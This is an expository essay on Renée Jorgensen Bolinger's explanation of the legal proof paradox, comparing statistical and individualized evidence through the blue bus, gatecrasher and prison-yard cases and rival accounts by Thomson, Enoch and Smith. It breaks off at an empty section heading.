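# Renée Jorgensen Bolinger on the asymmetry between statistical and individualized evidence

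## The legal proof paradox: why a high probability can fall short of a verdict

The proof paradox is a puzzle in the philosophy of law about why evidence that makes a defendant's guilt or liability very probable can seem too little for a verdict, while other evidence that makes it less probable seems enough. The puzzle centers on bare statistical evidence, which shows only how common a feature is in a group to which the accused person or firm belongs. Lawyers and philosophers contrast it with individualized evidence, such as a confession or eyewitness testimony, which they take to concern what this particular defendant did. In *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence* (2021), the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, who now publishes as Renée Jorgensen, explains the contrast without treating statistics as a defective kind of evidence. Two imaginary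 cases dominate the debate.

Suppose a bus injures a pedestrian at night and drives off. The Blue Bus Company runs 80 of the 100 buses on the route, a rival runs the other 20, and nobody can identify the bus. On the common view, the pedestrian should lose her suit against the Blue Bus Company. Now suppose instead that each company runs 50 buses, and a witness who is right 80% of the time in such light testifies that the bus was blue. The probability that the Blue Bus Company is responsible is again 80%, but this time a verdict for the pedestrian seems acceptable.

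In the second case, 1,000 people attend a rodeo, but only 10 bought tickets. The organizers sue one spectator, chosen at random, for entering without paying. There is a 99% chance that he did so, yet it seems wrong to find against him. The same evidence would count equally against everyone there, including the ten who paid. If a steward instead testified that she saw a spectator climbing the fence, and there was a 10% chance that she had identified the wrong man, a court could well find against him, even though the probability that he didn't pay would be only 90%.

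In the 1970s, the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen devised the gatecrasher example, which the legal scholar Frederick Schauer recounts in *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001). There are 1,000 spectators but only 499 tickets, so the probability that any one spectator got in without a ticket is 0.501, barely enough for a civil suit. The blue bus example is based on a real dispute. At about one in the morning on February 6, 1941, Betty Smith was driving through Winthrop, Massachusetts, when an oncoming bus forced her to the right and she hit a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". The Rapid Transit company held the sole franchise for a bus line on that street, and its timetable listed a 12:45 departure on a half-hour run along it. But the trial judge directed a verdict for the company, so the jury never considered whether the bus was the company's.

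The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, in *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945), agreed with the judge. It reasoned that a private or chartered bus could have been using the street, and that it was not enough that "perhaps the mathematical chances somewhat favor" Smith's claim. Similarly, the court said, the fact that colored cars made this year outnumber black ones does not warrant a finding that some undescribed new car is colored. In the court's view, the law required "actual belief" in the claim, derived from the evidence, even if some doubts remained.

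### Standards of proof and probability

A standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be before a court treats a claim as established. In most civil suits, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely than not to be true, a standard that American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence and English lawyers the balance of probabilities. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. It is natural to read both standards as probability thresholds, a view called legal probabilism. Ross, in *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox*, gives the usual thresholds as above 0.5 for civil cases and somewhere above 0.9 for criminal ones.

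The two cases are difficult for anyone who accepts that proof only requires a high enough probability. An 80% chance is well above the civil threshold, and a 99% chance would exceed most people's criminal threshold. Raising the threshold does not help, because we can always imagine a larger crowd with fewer tickets, and a threshold high enough to exclude every such crowd would also exclude ordinary eyewitness testimony.

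With rare exceptions, legal systems award a plaintiff everything or nothing. Schauer observes that a statistician might instead award $800 to a plaintiff who has $1,000 of damage and an 80% probability of being in the right, so that the award reflects the uncertainty. In criminal trials, hardly anyone would want a defendant who is 70% likely to be guilty to serve seven years of a ten-year sentence.

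Legal probabilism concerns the threshold. Bolinger gives a separate name, simple-probabilism, to a view about the evidence itself, namely that its power to justify can be read directly off the probability it gives. In symbols, where *p* is the disputed claim, evidence *e₁* is stronger than *e₂* if and only if

Pr(*p* | *e₁*) > Pr(*p* | *e₂*).

On this view, the rodeo's ticket count is better evidence than the steward's testimony, so a court that acts on the testimony has no reason not to act on the count. Bolinger's own example, a prison yard where most of the inmates join in an assault, has the same structure.

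One response to the paradox is the position Bolinger calls statistics-deficiency. Its defenders accept that statistical evidence can properly raise one's confidence in a claim, but they hold that it has a defect that prevents it from justifying full belief, amounting to knowledge, or justifying a verdict. Judith Thomson, David Enoch, Martin Smith and Sarah Moss have each given a different account of this defect.

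Bolinger treats *Trial by Mathematics*, a 1971 article by the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, as the canonical source of this skepticism. Tribe conceded in a footnote that all factual evidence is ultimately statistical, since no conclusion follows from data without some inductive step, but he opposed proof that draws explicit attention to that step by putting a number on it. Saks and Kidd (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Adjudication*, report that he would have let jurors see quantitative data in raw, descriptive form but barred experts from telling them how to analyze it or what to infer. He reached this position by weighing benefits against harms. One of the harms, on Schauer's account, was that openly acknowledging a chance of error might undermine public confidence in the courts.

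That is a reason for keeping numbers out of sight, but it does not show that they are poor evidence. Shaviro argues in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* that an eyewitness may be just as likely to be wrong, even though no one puts a figure on the risk, and that a difference "merely in overtness" seems too slight to matter much morally.

### Why "individualized" is hard to define

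Schauer argues that a witness's testimony about a defendant relies on generalizations, just as statistical evidence about a group does. He imagines that Betty Smith had a blind passenger who testified to hearing a bus. A court would believe the passenger because most sounds of that kind, in his experience, had come from buses, which is a generalization with exceptions. Sighted witnesses make the same kind of inference from what they see, though they rarely notice it. Ross concedes that the literature still lacks a clear statement of what makes evidence statistical, beyond the form in which a party presents it in court.

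Individualized evidence is not reliably more accurate, either. Schauer adapts an example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which 85% of a town's taxis are green and 15% are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. Out of 100 taxis, she would call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue, but also 17 of the 85 green ones. The chance that the taxi was blue is therefore 12 in 29, or about 41%. Most people wrongly side with the witness. A witness's reliability is not the same as the probability that her claim is true. In the blue bus case, the two are equal only when the companies run fleets of the same size.

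Bolinger makes a similar argument about identification. Suppose a witness says she saw someone of a certain height, build and hair color at the scene, and the defendant fits the description. Her testimony counts against him only because it is unlikely that someone else with all those features was there, and that is a claim about frequencies.

In *People v. Collins*, a prosecutor stated the premise aloud. Janet and Malcolm Collins stood trial for a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles after witnesses described a couple like them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Legal Probabilism* (2021), lists the figures that the prosecutor asked a mathematician to assume:

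| Feature | Assumed frequency |
|---|---|
| Bearded black man | 1 in 10 |
| Mustached man | 1 in 4 |
| Blond white woman | 1 in 3 |
| Woman wearing a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |
| Couple driving a yellow convertible | 1 in 10 |

The product of these was 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction in 1968. Nobody had obtained the frequencies by a reliable method, and multiplying them is valid only if the features are independent, which beards and mustaches are not, since men with beards often have mustaches. Also, even a correct figure would have given the chance that a random couple matched the description, which is different from the chance that a matching couple was innocent. If the prior probability of the Collinses' guilt was 1 in 6 million, the match would raise it only to about 0.7.

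Bolinger takes the case to illustrate how readily people dismiss a premise as statistical when it is stated explicitly, even though they accept it when it is implicit. But the errors in the calculation are reason enough for the reversal, so *Collins* is weak evidence that courts object to sound statistics.

If every kind of evidence depends on generalizations, critics of statistical evidence need something more specific to object to. Bolinger identifies it by distinguishing two forms of reasoning. The first, statistical inference, uses an observed sample to estimate something about a whole population. It can go wrong if the sample is unrepresentative or the measure is bad, but the main critics assume that the estimate is right, as in the rodeo example, where nobody disputes that 990 people entered without paying.

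The disputed step, which Bolinger calls actuarial inference, runs from a population to one of its members. Suppose we know that *x*% of group *G* (the reference class) have feature *F*, and that *a* belongs to *G*. We first set our confidence that an arbitrary member of *G* has *F* at *x*%. If we have no better information about *a*, we then set our confidence that *a* has *F* at the same figure. Bolinger asks what a court may do with that number.

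### What mock jurors do

In *Naked Statistical Evidence of Liability* (1992), the psychologist Gary Wells tested whether ordinary people share the philosophers' reaction. Participants acted as jurors in a lawsuit brought by a color-blind woman whose dog had been run over by a bus. Only the Blue Bus Company and the Grey Bus Company used the road. One group learned that the Blue Bus Company accounted for 80% of the traffic. Another group heard from a weigh-station attendant who had logged a blue bus at a time that fit the accident, then learned that 20% of his log entries were wrong. Both groups put the probability that a blue bus was responsible at about 80% on average, but only 8.2% of the first group found the company liable, compared with 67.1% of the second.

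Wells then varied the evidence. In one version, an official compared tire tracks from the scene with both fleets and found that they matched 80% of the blue buses and 20% of the grey ones. In another, the official used a technique that is right 80% of the time and said he believed a blue bus was responsible. Jurors tended to find the company liable only in the second version. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that people distrust statistics because statistics have no connection with the event, since the bus itself left the tracks. Wells suggested that evidence affects a verdict only if the facts of the case would bear on whether one believes the evidence. If the bus was grey, the attendant's entry was wrong, but the traffic figures stay the same.

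Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, reproduced the effect and argued against Wells's explanation of it. According to Tripp (2010), in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*, jurors in the 1999 study accepted a computer program's conclusion as willingly as a human witness's, so a preference for human testimony cannot be the cause. Jurors were less inclined to find the company liable when they could easily imagine that a grey bus had done it, but this explained only part of the pattern. Later work by Arkes, Shoots-Reinhard and Mayes (2012), in *Disjunction Between Probability and Verdict in Juror Decision Making*, suggests a moral cause. Jurors who agreed that it is unfair to blame a company for something it only probably did were much more inclined to find in its favor.

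The reaction is fairly robust, at least among people reading short case summaries. Tripp calls it a grave error of judgment, but that assumes the civil standard simply means "above 50%", which is part of the dispute.

### Whether courts reject bare statistics

Schauer regarded *Smith* as typical of American law both in 1945 and when he wrote, and thought that the overwhelming majority of American courts would reject the blue bus plaintiff's claim. He noted an exception, *Kaminsky v. Hertz* (1979), in which a Michigan court let a jury infer that Hertz owned a truck with Hertz markings because Hertz owned about 90% of the vehicles with those markings. Krauss argues in *Statistical Evidence* (2022) that statistics alone should be able to support a civil ruling or even a criminal conviction.

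Allen and Smiciklas (2022), in *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes*, argue that American courts have no general aversion to bare statistics. On their account, courts admit such evidence and let verdicts rest on it when the party offering it shows that it is reliable and fits the case. They attribute the belief in a general aversion to strange hypotheticals and a misunderstanding of how common law develops. On this view, *Smith* is one court's judgment that one plaintiff had too little evidence, since she offered nothing on how often chartered or private buses used the street. Schauer knew of this reading but rejected it because the tenor of the opinion suggested to him that such figures would not have helped her. The passage about colored and black cars supports him. But a single opinion cannot establish what courts do in general, and in 2014 the same Massachusetts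 court upheld a conviction on fingerprint evidence that it described as "necessarily probabilistic" in nature.

DNA is the hardest case for the claim that courts reject bare statistics. In a cold hit, DNA from a crime scene matches a profile that the police already hold for some unrelated reason, and nothing else points to the person. Allen and Smiciklas cite *Wilson v. DPP* (2017), in which the Irish Supreme Court upheld a conviction with no other evidence of identity. The expert there, whom Ross quotes, put the chance that a random unrelated person would share the profile at one in a thousand million. In a population of five million, roughly Ireland's, the expected number of chance matches is 0.005. But if the figure were one in ten million, a country of 60 million would contain about six unrelated people who match by chance.

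A defender of the traditional view can answer that DNA is not bare statistical evidence, because the culprit left it at the scene. Wells similarly reserved the term "naked" for probabilities that the event itself did not create. Allen and Smiciklas reply that a trace incriminates the defendant only through an estimate of how rare the profile is, and that American law makes no such distinction. Some jurisdictions elsewhere do not convict where DNA is the sole evidence of identity. Ross finds it implausible that bare statistics are always acceptable, since that would mean convicting people on figures about their race or sex, but he leaves open whether they are sometimes acceptable or never. If *Wilson* was rightly decided and DNA does count as statistical, they are sometimes acceptable, and a defect common to all statistical evidence cannot explain why a high probability can fall short of a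 verdict.

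## The prison yard: Bolinger's explanation

Bolinger starts from what a court does when it gives a verdict. Her example, which goes back to a 1979 article by the legal scholar Charles Nesson, has two versions. In the first, 100 prisoners are exercising in a yard when 95 of them assault a guard together. Security footage shows the other five standing against the wall and refusing to take part, but it is too grainy to identify them, and the guard cannot identify his attackers. Prosecutors charge Alex because he was in the yard, which makes it 95% likely that he joined in. In the second version, a single prisoner attacks a guard, and an eyewitness who is right 85% of the time in such conditions testifies that it was Alex.

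Three judgments about these cases seem true:

1. The evidence makes Alex's guilt more probable in the first version than in the second.
2. In the first version, the evidence is not enough to establish his guilt.
3. In the second version, it is enough.

Nobody who accepts simple-probabilism can hold all three. Defenders of statistics-deficiency can, because they think the evidence in the first version is of a defective kind. Bolinger also accepts all three, but she does so because she thinks the two versions differ in how much support a court needs before it may treat Alex's guilt as established.

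The 85% figure assumes that each of the 100 prisoners was equally likely to be the attacker and that the witness, when mistaken, is equally likely to pick any of the others. Under these assumptions, her accuracy equals the probability that she is right on a given occasion. The two can otherwise differ, as the taxi example showed.

### Treating a question as closed

People and institutions can keep track of only a few possibilities, so they take for granted many things that are less than certain. Bolinger calls this settling. A traveler who has settled that her train leaves at nine will order a taxi and set an alarm on that assumption, although she would admit that timetables change. A reasoner with unlimited capacity would not need to settle, because she could give every possibility her evidence left open a degree of confidence and weigh them all in every decision.

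An agent who is still keeping track of whether a claim *p* is true compares how each option would turn out if *p* were true with how it would turn out if *p* were false. Once she has settled that *p*, she considers only the first. This saves effort but discards information about how likely *p* was to be false. Discarding that information is irrational if the remaining doubt could change what she ought to do, or if new evidence might change her confidence a good deal. Bolinger therefore proposes the Rational Settling Constraint, under which an agent may settle that *p* on some evidence only if her confidence in *p*, given that evidence, is both resilient and practically adequate for every decision she can foresee that depends on *p*.

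In her view, a conviction is a way of settling because a court that convicts Alex will sentence him as a guilty man, without taking 5% off his term for the remaining doubt. Nobody in the courtroom has to be certain of his guilt, or even to believe in it. The constraint follows from what settling is, so it should apply to institutions as well as people.

Bolinger is extending an argument she first made about individuals, in *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations*. In one case from that paper, the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club, where he was a member, when a woman took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. All the other Black men in the club were attendants, so her guess was very probable on her evidence, but Bolinger holds that the woman should not have accepted it on the basis of his race.

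### Resilience

A degree of confidence is resilient if we should not expect new evidence to change it much. Suppose one person has tossed a coin a thousand times and another has only glanced at it. Both may put the chance of heads at 50%, but a run of ten heads should change the second person's estimate more.

Bolinger argues that an estimate based on a group is usually fragile. It relies on the premise that Alex is as likely to have taken part as any other prisoner in the yard, and almost anything we learn about him can undermine that premise. Suppose he turns out to be a pacifist, and only 5% of pacifists ever take part in assaults. He now belongs to two reference classes, one with a rate of 95% and the other 5%, and neither rate gives the chance that a pacifist in that yard joined in.

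Dividing the original group more finely can have the same effect. In the fall of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments the pattern reversed, because women had applied in larger numbers to the most selective ones. Suppose one department admits 48 of 80 men (60%) and 13 of 20 women (65%), while a more selective one admits 4 of 20 men (20%) and 20 of 80 women (25%). Women do better in both departments, but overall 52 of the 100 men get in and only 33 of the 100 women. Someone who had used the overall figures to conclude that a particular man had a better chance than a particular woman would have to reverse that conclusion on learning that both had applied to the same department.

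Bolinger concludes that group-based evidence will seldom be resilient enough to settle a question, though she allows that it sometimes could be.

### What an error would cost

An agent's confidence in *p* is practically adequate if she would rank the same option highest whether she took her remaining doubt into account or simply assumed *p*. The worse it would be to act on *p* if it were false, the more confident she has to be.

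In a criminal trial, the most obvious cost of an error is that the court punishes an innocent person. Bolinger thinks that relying on group membership adds to this cost, because the court then exposes the person to the risk on account of the group he belongs to. Although only one defendant is on trial, a policy of counting membership as evidence of guilt makes every innocent member more likely to suffer a false conviction if he ever comes to trial. How serious this is depends on the group:

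- **Whether people can avoid belonging to it.** People have a strong complaint against extra risk because of their race, gender or height, which they did not choose.
- **Whether they are entitled to belong to it.** A religion may be a choice, but nobody should have to give it up to be safe from false conviction. Members of a gang have a weaker complaint.
- **How lasting it is, and how often courts use it.** The risk falls on the same people again and again if the group is stable. A group such as the people who fit one witness's very specific description hardly outlasts the case.

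Other evidence can weaken a person's complaint about being wrongly convicted. Suppose Alex is innocent but freely signs a confession. He still suffers if the court convicts him, but he can hardly complain that it believed him. Bolinger explains this by a principle she calls Responsible Claim Mitigation. If someone responsibly does something avoidable that means *p*, he has a weaker complaint against others for concluding that *p*, and so a weaker complaint about the harm he suffers if they are wrong. A confession extracted by threats, or in an intimidating plea bargain, would probably not have this effect. Behavior also doesn't count as avoidable if a person could avoid it only by giving up something he is morally entitled to.

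Bolinger suggests that incriminating behavior a court observes directly also weakens a defendant's complaint, and that an eyewitness's report of such behavior may weaken it too, though less. In the second prison yard, the remaining 15% risk of error falls either at random or on whoever happens to look like the attacker, and only once. So the stakes there are no higher than usual, and perhaps lower.

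Bolinger gives no figures, but an illustration that is not hers shows how a lower probability could then be enough. Let *B* be the benefit of convicting a guilty defendant instead of acquitting him, and *C* the cost of convicting an innocent one. If *p* is now the probability of guilt, convicting does more good than harm on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is to say when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*).

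If group-based evidence makes a false conviction 24 times as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold is 24/25, or 0.96, and the 95% case falls short. If a false conviction based on an eyewitness is only 4 times as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.80, and the 85% case passes.

By the same formula, the 95% case fails only if *C* is more than 19 times *B*, and the 85% case passes only if *C* is less than about 5.7 times *B*. *C*/*B* must therefore be more than three times as high in the first yard as in the second. Bolinger argues that it is higher, but she does not estimate by how much. A threshold of 0.80 is well below the 0.9 or more that people usually associate with the criminal standard.

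Larger yards make the problem worse. Ross (2021), in *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence*, uses a version with 99 attackers out of 100, and Steele and Colyvan (2023), in *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, point out that we could imagine 999 out of 1,000. For the case against a prisoner to fail in these versions, *C* would have to be more than 99 or 999 times *B*. But convicting an innocent man is no worse in a bigger yard, so anyone who would still acquit in the largest yard needs a reason other than the stakes.

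### Does the account fit the prison yard?

Resilience might supply that reason, but in Ross's version of the case, no further information is available. If nothing more can ever turn up, the estimate will stay at 99%, and in the most natural sense it is perfectly resilient. Bolinger could answer that the estimate would move if evidence did arrive. However, she cares about resilience because a question is worth keeping open while the answer may change, and that reason doesn't apply if the answer cannot change.

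Bolinger's own version leaves out the stipulation, and Steele and Colyvan doubt that readers accept it when it is included. People may find it hard to believe, for instance, that nobody could obtain better video. If so, even in versions that rule out missing evidence, the common reluctance to convict may be a response to it, as Bolinger's account would predict. Steele and Colyvan also suspect that some readers are reacting to the unfairness of singling out one man when all 100 are equally likely to be guilty. They feel no strong reluctance to convict all 100.

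It is also doubtful that the eyewitness evidence is more resilient. Steele and Colyvan argue that any verdict resting on a single line of evidence, including the word of one eyewitness, is vulnerable to the discovery of a mistake in it. A calculation supports them. Suppose someone gives Alex an alibi that is ten times as likely if he is innocent as if he is guilty. In the first yard, the odds of his guilt fall from 19 to 1 to 1.9 to 1, or about 66%. In the second, they fall from about 5.7 to 1 to about 0.57 to 1, or 36%. The alibi lowers the probability of guilt more in the eyewitness case because that case was weaker to begin with. Bolinger's argument works better for discoveries that replace the group figure, as when Alex turns out to belong to a narrower group with its own known figure.

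The stakes are also in doubt. Ross says that prisoners who happen to be exercising when a riot breaks out are not a stable demographic group, and by Bolinger's criteria a one-off group raises the stakes of error very little. Bolinger notes that the prisoners may not have been free to leave the yard, in which case they could not have avoided being in the group. She could add that inmates have to go out to the yard every day, so a rule of convicting whoever was present would threaten the same men repeatedly. That would help her case only if such assaults were common, and Ross thinks cases of this kind are relatively rare.

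Responsible Claim Mitigation also does not clearly lower the stakes in the second yard. A man who falsely confesses has produced the misleading evidence himself. But if the eyewitness is mistaken, Alex did nothing to produce the testimony, and it is hard to see why a report of somebody else's behavior should weaken his complaint. Bolinger claims only that such testimony does not strengthen it.

So Bolinger's account explains the prison yard less well than it explains confessions or statistics about race, where the group is stable and nobody can leave it. She accepts something close to this. Some people see nothing wrong with convicting in the first yard but would object if the figure concerned an ethnic group, and she counts it as an advantage that her view can explain why. Her view gives less support to someone who is certain that Alex should go free whatever the yard was like.

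### Courts and individual reasoners

Ross objects to arguments that apply to courts the standards we use for judging individual belief. Suppose a confidential file shows, from DNA evidence, a 999,999 in 1,000,000 chance that your new neighbor committed a series of murders. Perhaps you should not believe outright that he did, since your evidence is only statistical. This hardly matters, because you can refuse to let him babysit or hold your spare key while believing only that he is very probably guilty. A court, however, must either convict or acquit. Even if individuals should believe only that he is probably guilty, it does not follow that a court with the same evidence should acquit him.

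David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher go further. According to Ross (2022), they say that using the theory of individual knowledge to understand courts is like using studies of intelligence to understand military intelligence.

Neither of Ross's two articles is a reply to Bolinger's chapter. The earlier one, which appeared online in 2019, lists her paper on racial generalizations among works that at least suggest the approach he rejects. Steele and Colyvan also cite only that paper. She holds that how morally bad an error is depends on the type of evidence, and they regard this view as compatible with their own.

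Part of Ross's objection does not apply to the chapter, since Bolinger does not require a court to believe or know that the defendant is guilty. Practical adequacy also works for an agent with only two options, as the formula above shows, provided that we count the harm of acquitting the guilty. Resilience is harder to apply to courts, because an individual who declines to settle a question can keep investigating and hedge in the meantime, whereas a court that declines to convict normally has to acquit. A fragile estimate is a good reason for prosecutors to keep investigating before a trial, but a weaker reason for a court to acquit once there is no more evidence to find.

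Ross thinks a court could reasonably acquit in the prison yard case to protect public confidence, because doing so would seldom let anyone escape justice. He would not extend this to a sexual assault case in which the DNA evidence leaves a one in a billion chance of error, because such cases are not particularly rare and often have no other evidence.

### Excluding statistics as a policy

Evidence that is too weak to justify a verdict by itself can still be worth considering. Bolinger argues separately that courts should refuse to consider some statistics at all, and her reasons for this are explicitly moral.

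Bolinger is responding to a dispute about *United States v. Shonubi* (1997), an appeal over a drug courier's sentence. The trial court had based the sentence partly on an estimate of how much he had smuggled over time, which it drew from the habits of other smugglers. Judge Newman vacated the sentence because the figures were not "specific evidence". Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson praised the decision in 2001. They stressed that it is hard to choose the right reference class and that such figures are only loosely connected with the defendant's own agency.

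The legal scholar Peter Tillers replied in 2005 that the distinction between specific and non-specific evidence is "almost unintelligible", and that a consistent ban on non-specific evidence would rule out even inferences from a person's own past behavior. He thought that only justice or social policy could justify excluding such evidence, but that it was wishful thinking to let those considerations govern what we infer, because people will always be judged by signs they did not create.

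Bolinger agrees that the reasons for excluding statistical evidence are moral, but thinks they are appropriate in court. Individuals may be free to decide how to balance finding truths against avoiding errors, but a court acts for a state that has to protect people from both crime and false conviction. The state also has to distribute the remaining risk of error fairly, so a rule of evidence can be unjust even if it makes verdicts more accurate overall.

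The injustice extends to people who never stand trial. Rules of evidence are public, so members of a suspect group would know that they were more likely to be falsely convicted. Some would worry, and some would avoid the police, government offices and public places where they might look suspicious. This is bad for them and, in the long run, for everyone else. Bolinger thinks the case for excluding statistical evidence is strongest when it is based on race, gender, religion or sexual orientation.

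She adds that courts lose little by excluding this evidence, because it generally has little value as proof. This claim is less secure than the moral argument. Ross gives the example of a murder suspect who owns a set of kitchen knives. A court may hear this evidence even though it could never support a conviction alone. A fragile statistic might similarly decide a case when combined with other evidence, and a court that excluded it would then lose some accuracy for the sake of fairness.

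The same reasoning applies to individualized evidence. Bolinger concedes that if eyewitnesses wrongly identify Black men more often than others, Black men have a complaint against the use of eyewitness testimony, in proportion to the bias. She treats this as a matter of fairness, but the bias also weakens the evidence. Suppose that 20 of the 100 men in the second yard are Black, that Alex is one of them, and that whenever the witness is mistaken, she names a Black prisoner. The witness is still right 85% of the time, but her identification of Alex is only about 53% likely to be correct.

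## The blue bus and the gatecrasher: rival explanations compared

Most of Bolinger's rivals try to identify a defect in bare statistics, and they usually test their proposals on the blue bus and gatecrasher cases.

### Causal links

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that people find these cases lacking a causal connection between the evidence and the deed. If a blue bus hit the pedestrian, that explains why the witness saw a blue bus. The company's 80% share of the buses has no such connection with the accident. At the rodeo, a man who climbs the fence causes the steward to see him do it, but he has almost no effect on the number of tickets sold or the size of the crowd.

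Individualized evidence can also be an earlier event that helps to explain the deed. In Thomson's version of the bus case, which uses taxis, a drunken brawl at a company party would count against the company because it would help to explain the crash. Statistics can be individualized evidence too. If the racial makeup of a firm's workforce differs widely from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the firm's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

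Thomson thinks a causal link matters because it can supply a guarantee. Suppose Alfred believes that Bert will lose a lottery because Bert holds only 5 of the 100 tickets. Even if Bert loses, Alfred did not know that he would and was just lucky to be right. Alice believes that Bertha will lose because the seller tore up Bertha's stub before the draw, which guarantees that she will lose. Jurors impose liability on a defendant by declaring him guilty, so Thomson thinks they need to be sure that they have a guarantee. How sure they need to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. If you put cold chicken in the icebox this morning, you can tell a guest that it is there, but you should look first if the guest would suffer some terrible loss were you wrong.

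Gardiner, in *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*, discusses a counterexample by the philosopher Michael Blome-Tillmann. Fern is the first to notice that a venue's gate is open. Others see her slip in and follow, until 80 people are inside, although the venue sold only 10 seats. Fern's conduct helped produce the figure the police use against her, yet convicting her on it seems no fairer than convicting anyone else. Thomson could reply that the figure counts against Fern only because she is one of the 80, as are the ten who paid, and not because she went first.

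A mistaken witness poses another difficulty. If the bus was grey, no blue bus caused the testimony, so by Thomson's test there was no individualized evidence that it was blue. But in a civil case, Thomson requires only that the jury think it more likely than not that they have such a guarantee. A witness who is right 80% of the time can meet that requirement even when she is wrong, while the market share offers no guarantee. It is hard to see why the company should care about this difference, since either way it runs a 20% risk of paying for another firm's accident.

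Bolinger also thinks that how confident a court must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, but she means confidence that the claim is true, not that something guarantees its truth. Her view therefore allows a court to decide a question on a bare statistic when an error would do little harm.

### Sensitivity and incentives

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, reject Thomson's causal theory of knowledge and start from sensitivity instead. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. Suppose your lottery ticket had a one in a million chance of winning, and the draw has taken place. You do not know from the odds alone that you lost, because you would believe the same thing if you had won. If you check the winning numbers in a newspaper, you do know, even if the chance of a misprint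 makes you just as likely to be wrong. If you had won, the paper would probably have printed your numbers.

If the bus had been grey, the witness would probably have said so, but the Blue Bus Company would still have run 80% of the buses. If the man at the rodeo had bought a ticket, the steward would probably not have reported him, but about 99% of the crowd would still have got in without paying.

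Enoch and his co-authors think this explains why people distrust the statistics but does not justify a court in rejecting them. They ask you to choose a criminal justice system for your children. System A convicts only on knowledge, or only on sensitive evidence. System B does worse by such standards but is less likely to convict the innocent. They regard a preference for A as "epistemological fetishism", since it exposes your children to a higher risk of wrongful conviction without giving them anything of value in return. A later paper, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, limits the point to the design of evidence law and leaves open whether a conscientious juror should care about knowledge.

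Their own justification concerns incentives and adapts legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's argument about character evidence. Suppose John is outside a stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket. If 98% of the crowd are gatecrashers and courts convict on that figure, they will convict him whether he pays or not, so he has no incentive to pay. If courts rely on stewards and cameras instead, paying protects him. If he sneaks in anyway and is convicted, the verdict is sensitive because the courts would not have convicted him had he paid. The same kind of evidence therefore supports both knowledge and good incentives.

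Gardiner replies that few cases work like this. Most thefts and assaults would not happen if the offender held back, and then there would be no investigation and no statistic to use against him. Enoch and Fisher, in *Sense and "Sensitivity"*, accept that courts should admit statistics for some types of offense but not others. Gardiner thinks this concedes almost all of her point, because they would then admit statistics for most crimes. She also doubts that an argument about incentives can explain why convicting someone on a statistic seems to wrong him.

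The bus company is a harder case for the incentive argument. Enoch and colleagues acknowledge that the company's incentives concern matters such as precautions and drivers' hours, and that only the facts of a given case can show how they work out. If any company's incentives suffered, it would be the smaller one's, since it would never lose a case decided on market share. But, as Gardiner points out, it could still lose the many cases with other evidence.

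In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, Smith objects to sensitivity itself. Suppose a witness truthfully reports a blue bus, but has a grudge against the company and would have blamed it anyway. Her evidence is insensitive, yet a court that doesn't know about the grudge can properly rely on it. Now suppose that 100 people carry televisions out of a store during looting, and only one of them paid. Joe stole his on impulse when he saw others stealing, and would otherwise have gone home without one. The evidence that he was carrying a television is then sensitive to his guilt, but it still seems too weak to convict him. A court would also already have to know what happened to find out whether evidence is sensitive. Enoch and colleagues answer that good testimony is sensitive, whereas even good statistics are not.

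Enoch and his co-authors ask how a rule of evidence affects people who are deciding whether to commit a crime, while Bolinger asks which innocent people will bear the rule's mistakes. They reject one version of that concern because a court that relies on a statistic still punishes the defendant for the crime, not for belonging to a group, and because accurate evidence protects the innocent. Bolinger can accept both points, because her complaint is about who bears the errors that remain.

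### Errors that call for explanation

Smith proposes requiring normic support instead of sensitivity. Evidence normically supports a verdict if the evidence being true and the verdict false would need more explanation than both being true. If the witness reports a blue bus but the bus was grey, there must be some explanation, such as that she lied or hallucinated, or that another firm had copied the company's logo. If the bus was grey despite the company's 80% share, there is nothing to explain, since one bus in five is grey. The same is true if the man at the rodeo was one of the ten who paid.

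A court can apply this test using only the evidence before it, and a mistaken verdict can pass. Smith suggests combining the test with a probability threshold, because testimony can pass and still be quite likely to be wrong.

DNA evidence is a harder case for Smith's test. A chance match needs no special explanation, so the test would block any conviction based on a cold hit alone. Anyone who thinks the Irish Supreme Court decided *Wilson* correctly has a reason to reject the test. Smith admits this conflict and admits that he has not shown why normic support should matter in law. Enoch and colleagues doubt that it should, because an error that calls for explanation harms an innocent defendant just as much as one that doesn't. Gardiner replies that a court wrongs the defendant if "you win some you lose some" is all it can say about its mistake.

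On Bolinger's view, an explanation for the error weakens the defendant's complaint only if the defendant's own actions are part of it, as when he freely signs a false confession. If a rival copied a bus company's logo, the company did nothing to mislead the court, so the explanation does not weaken its complaint.

### Knowledge and the possible exception

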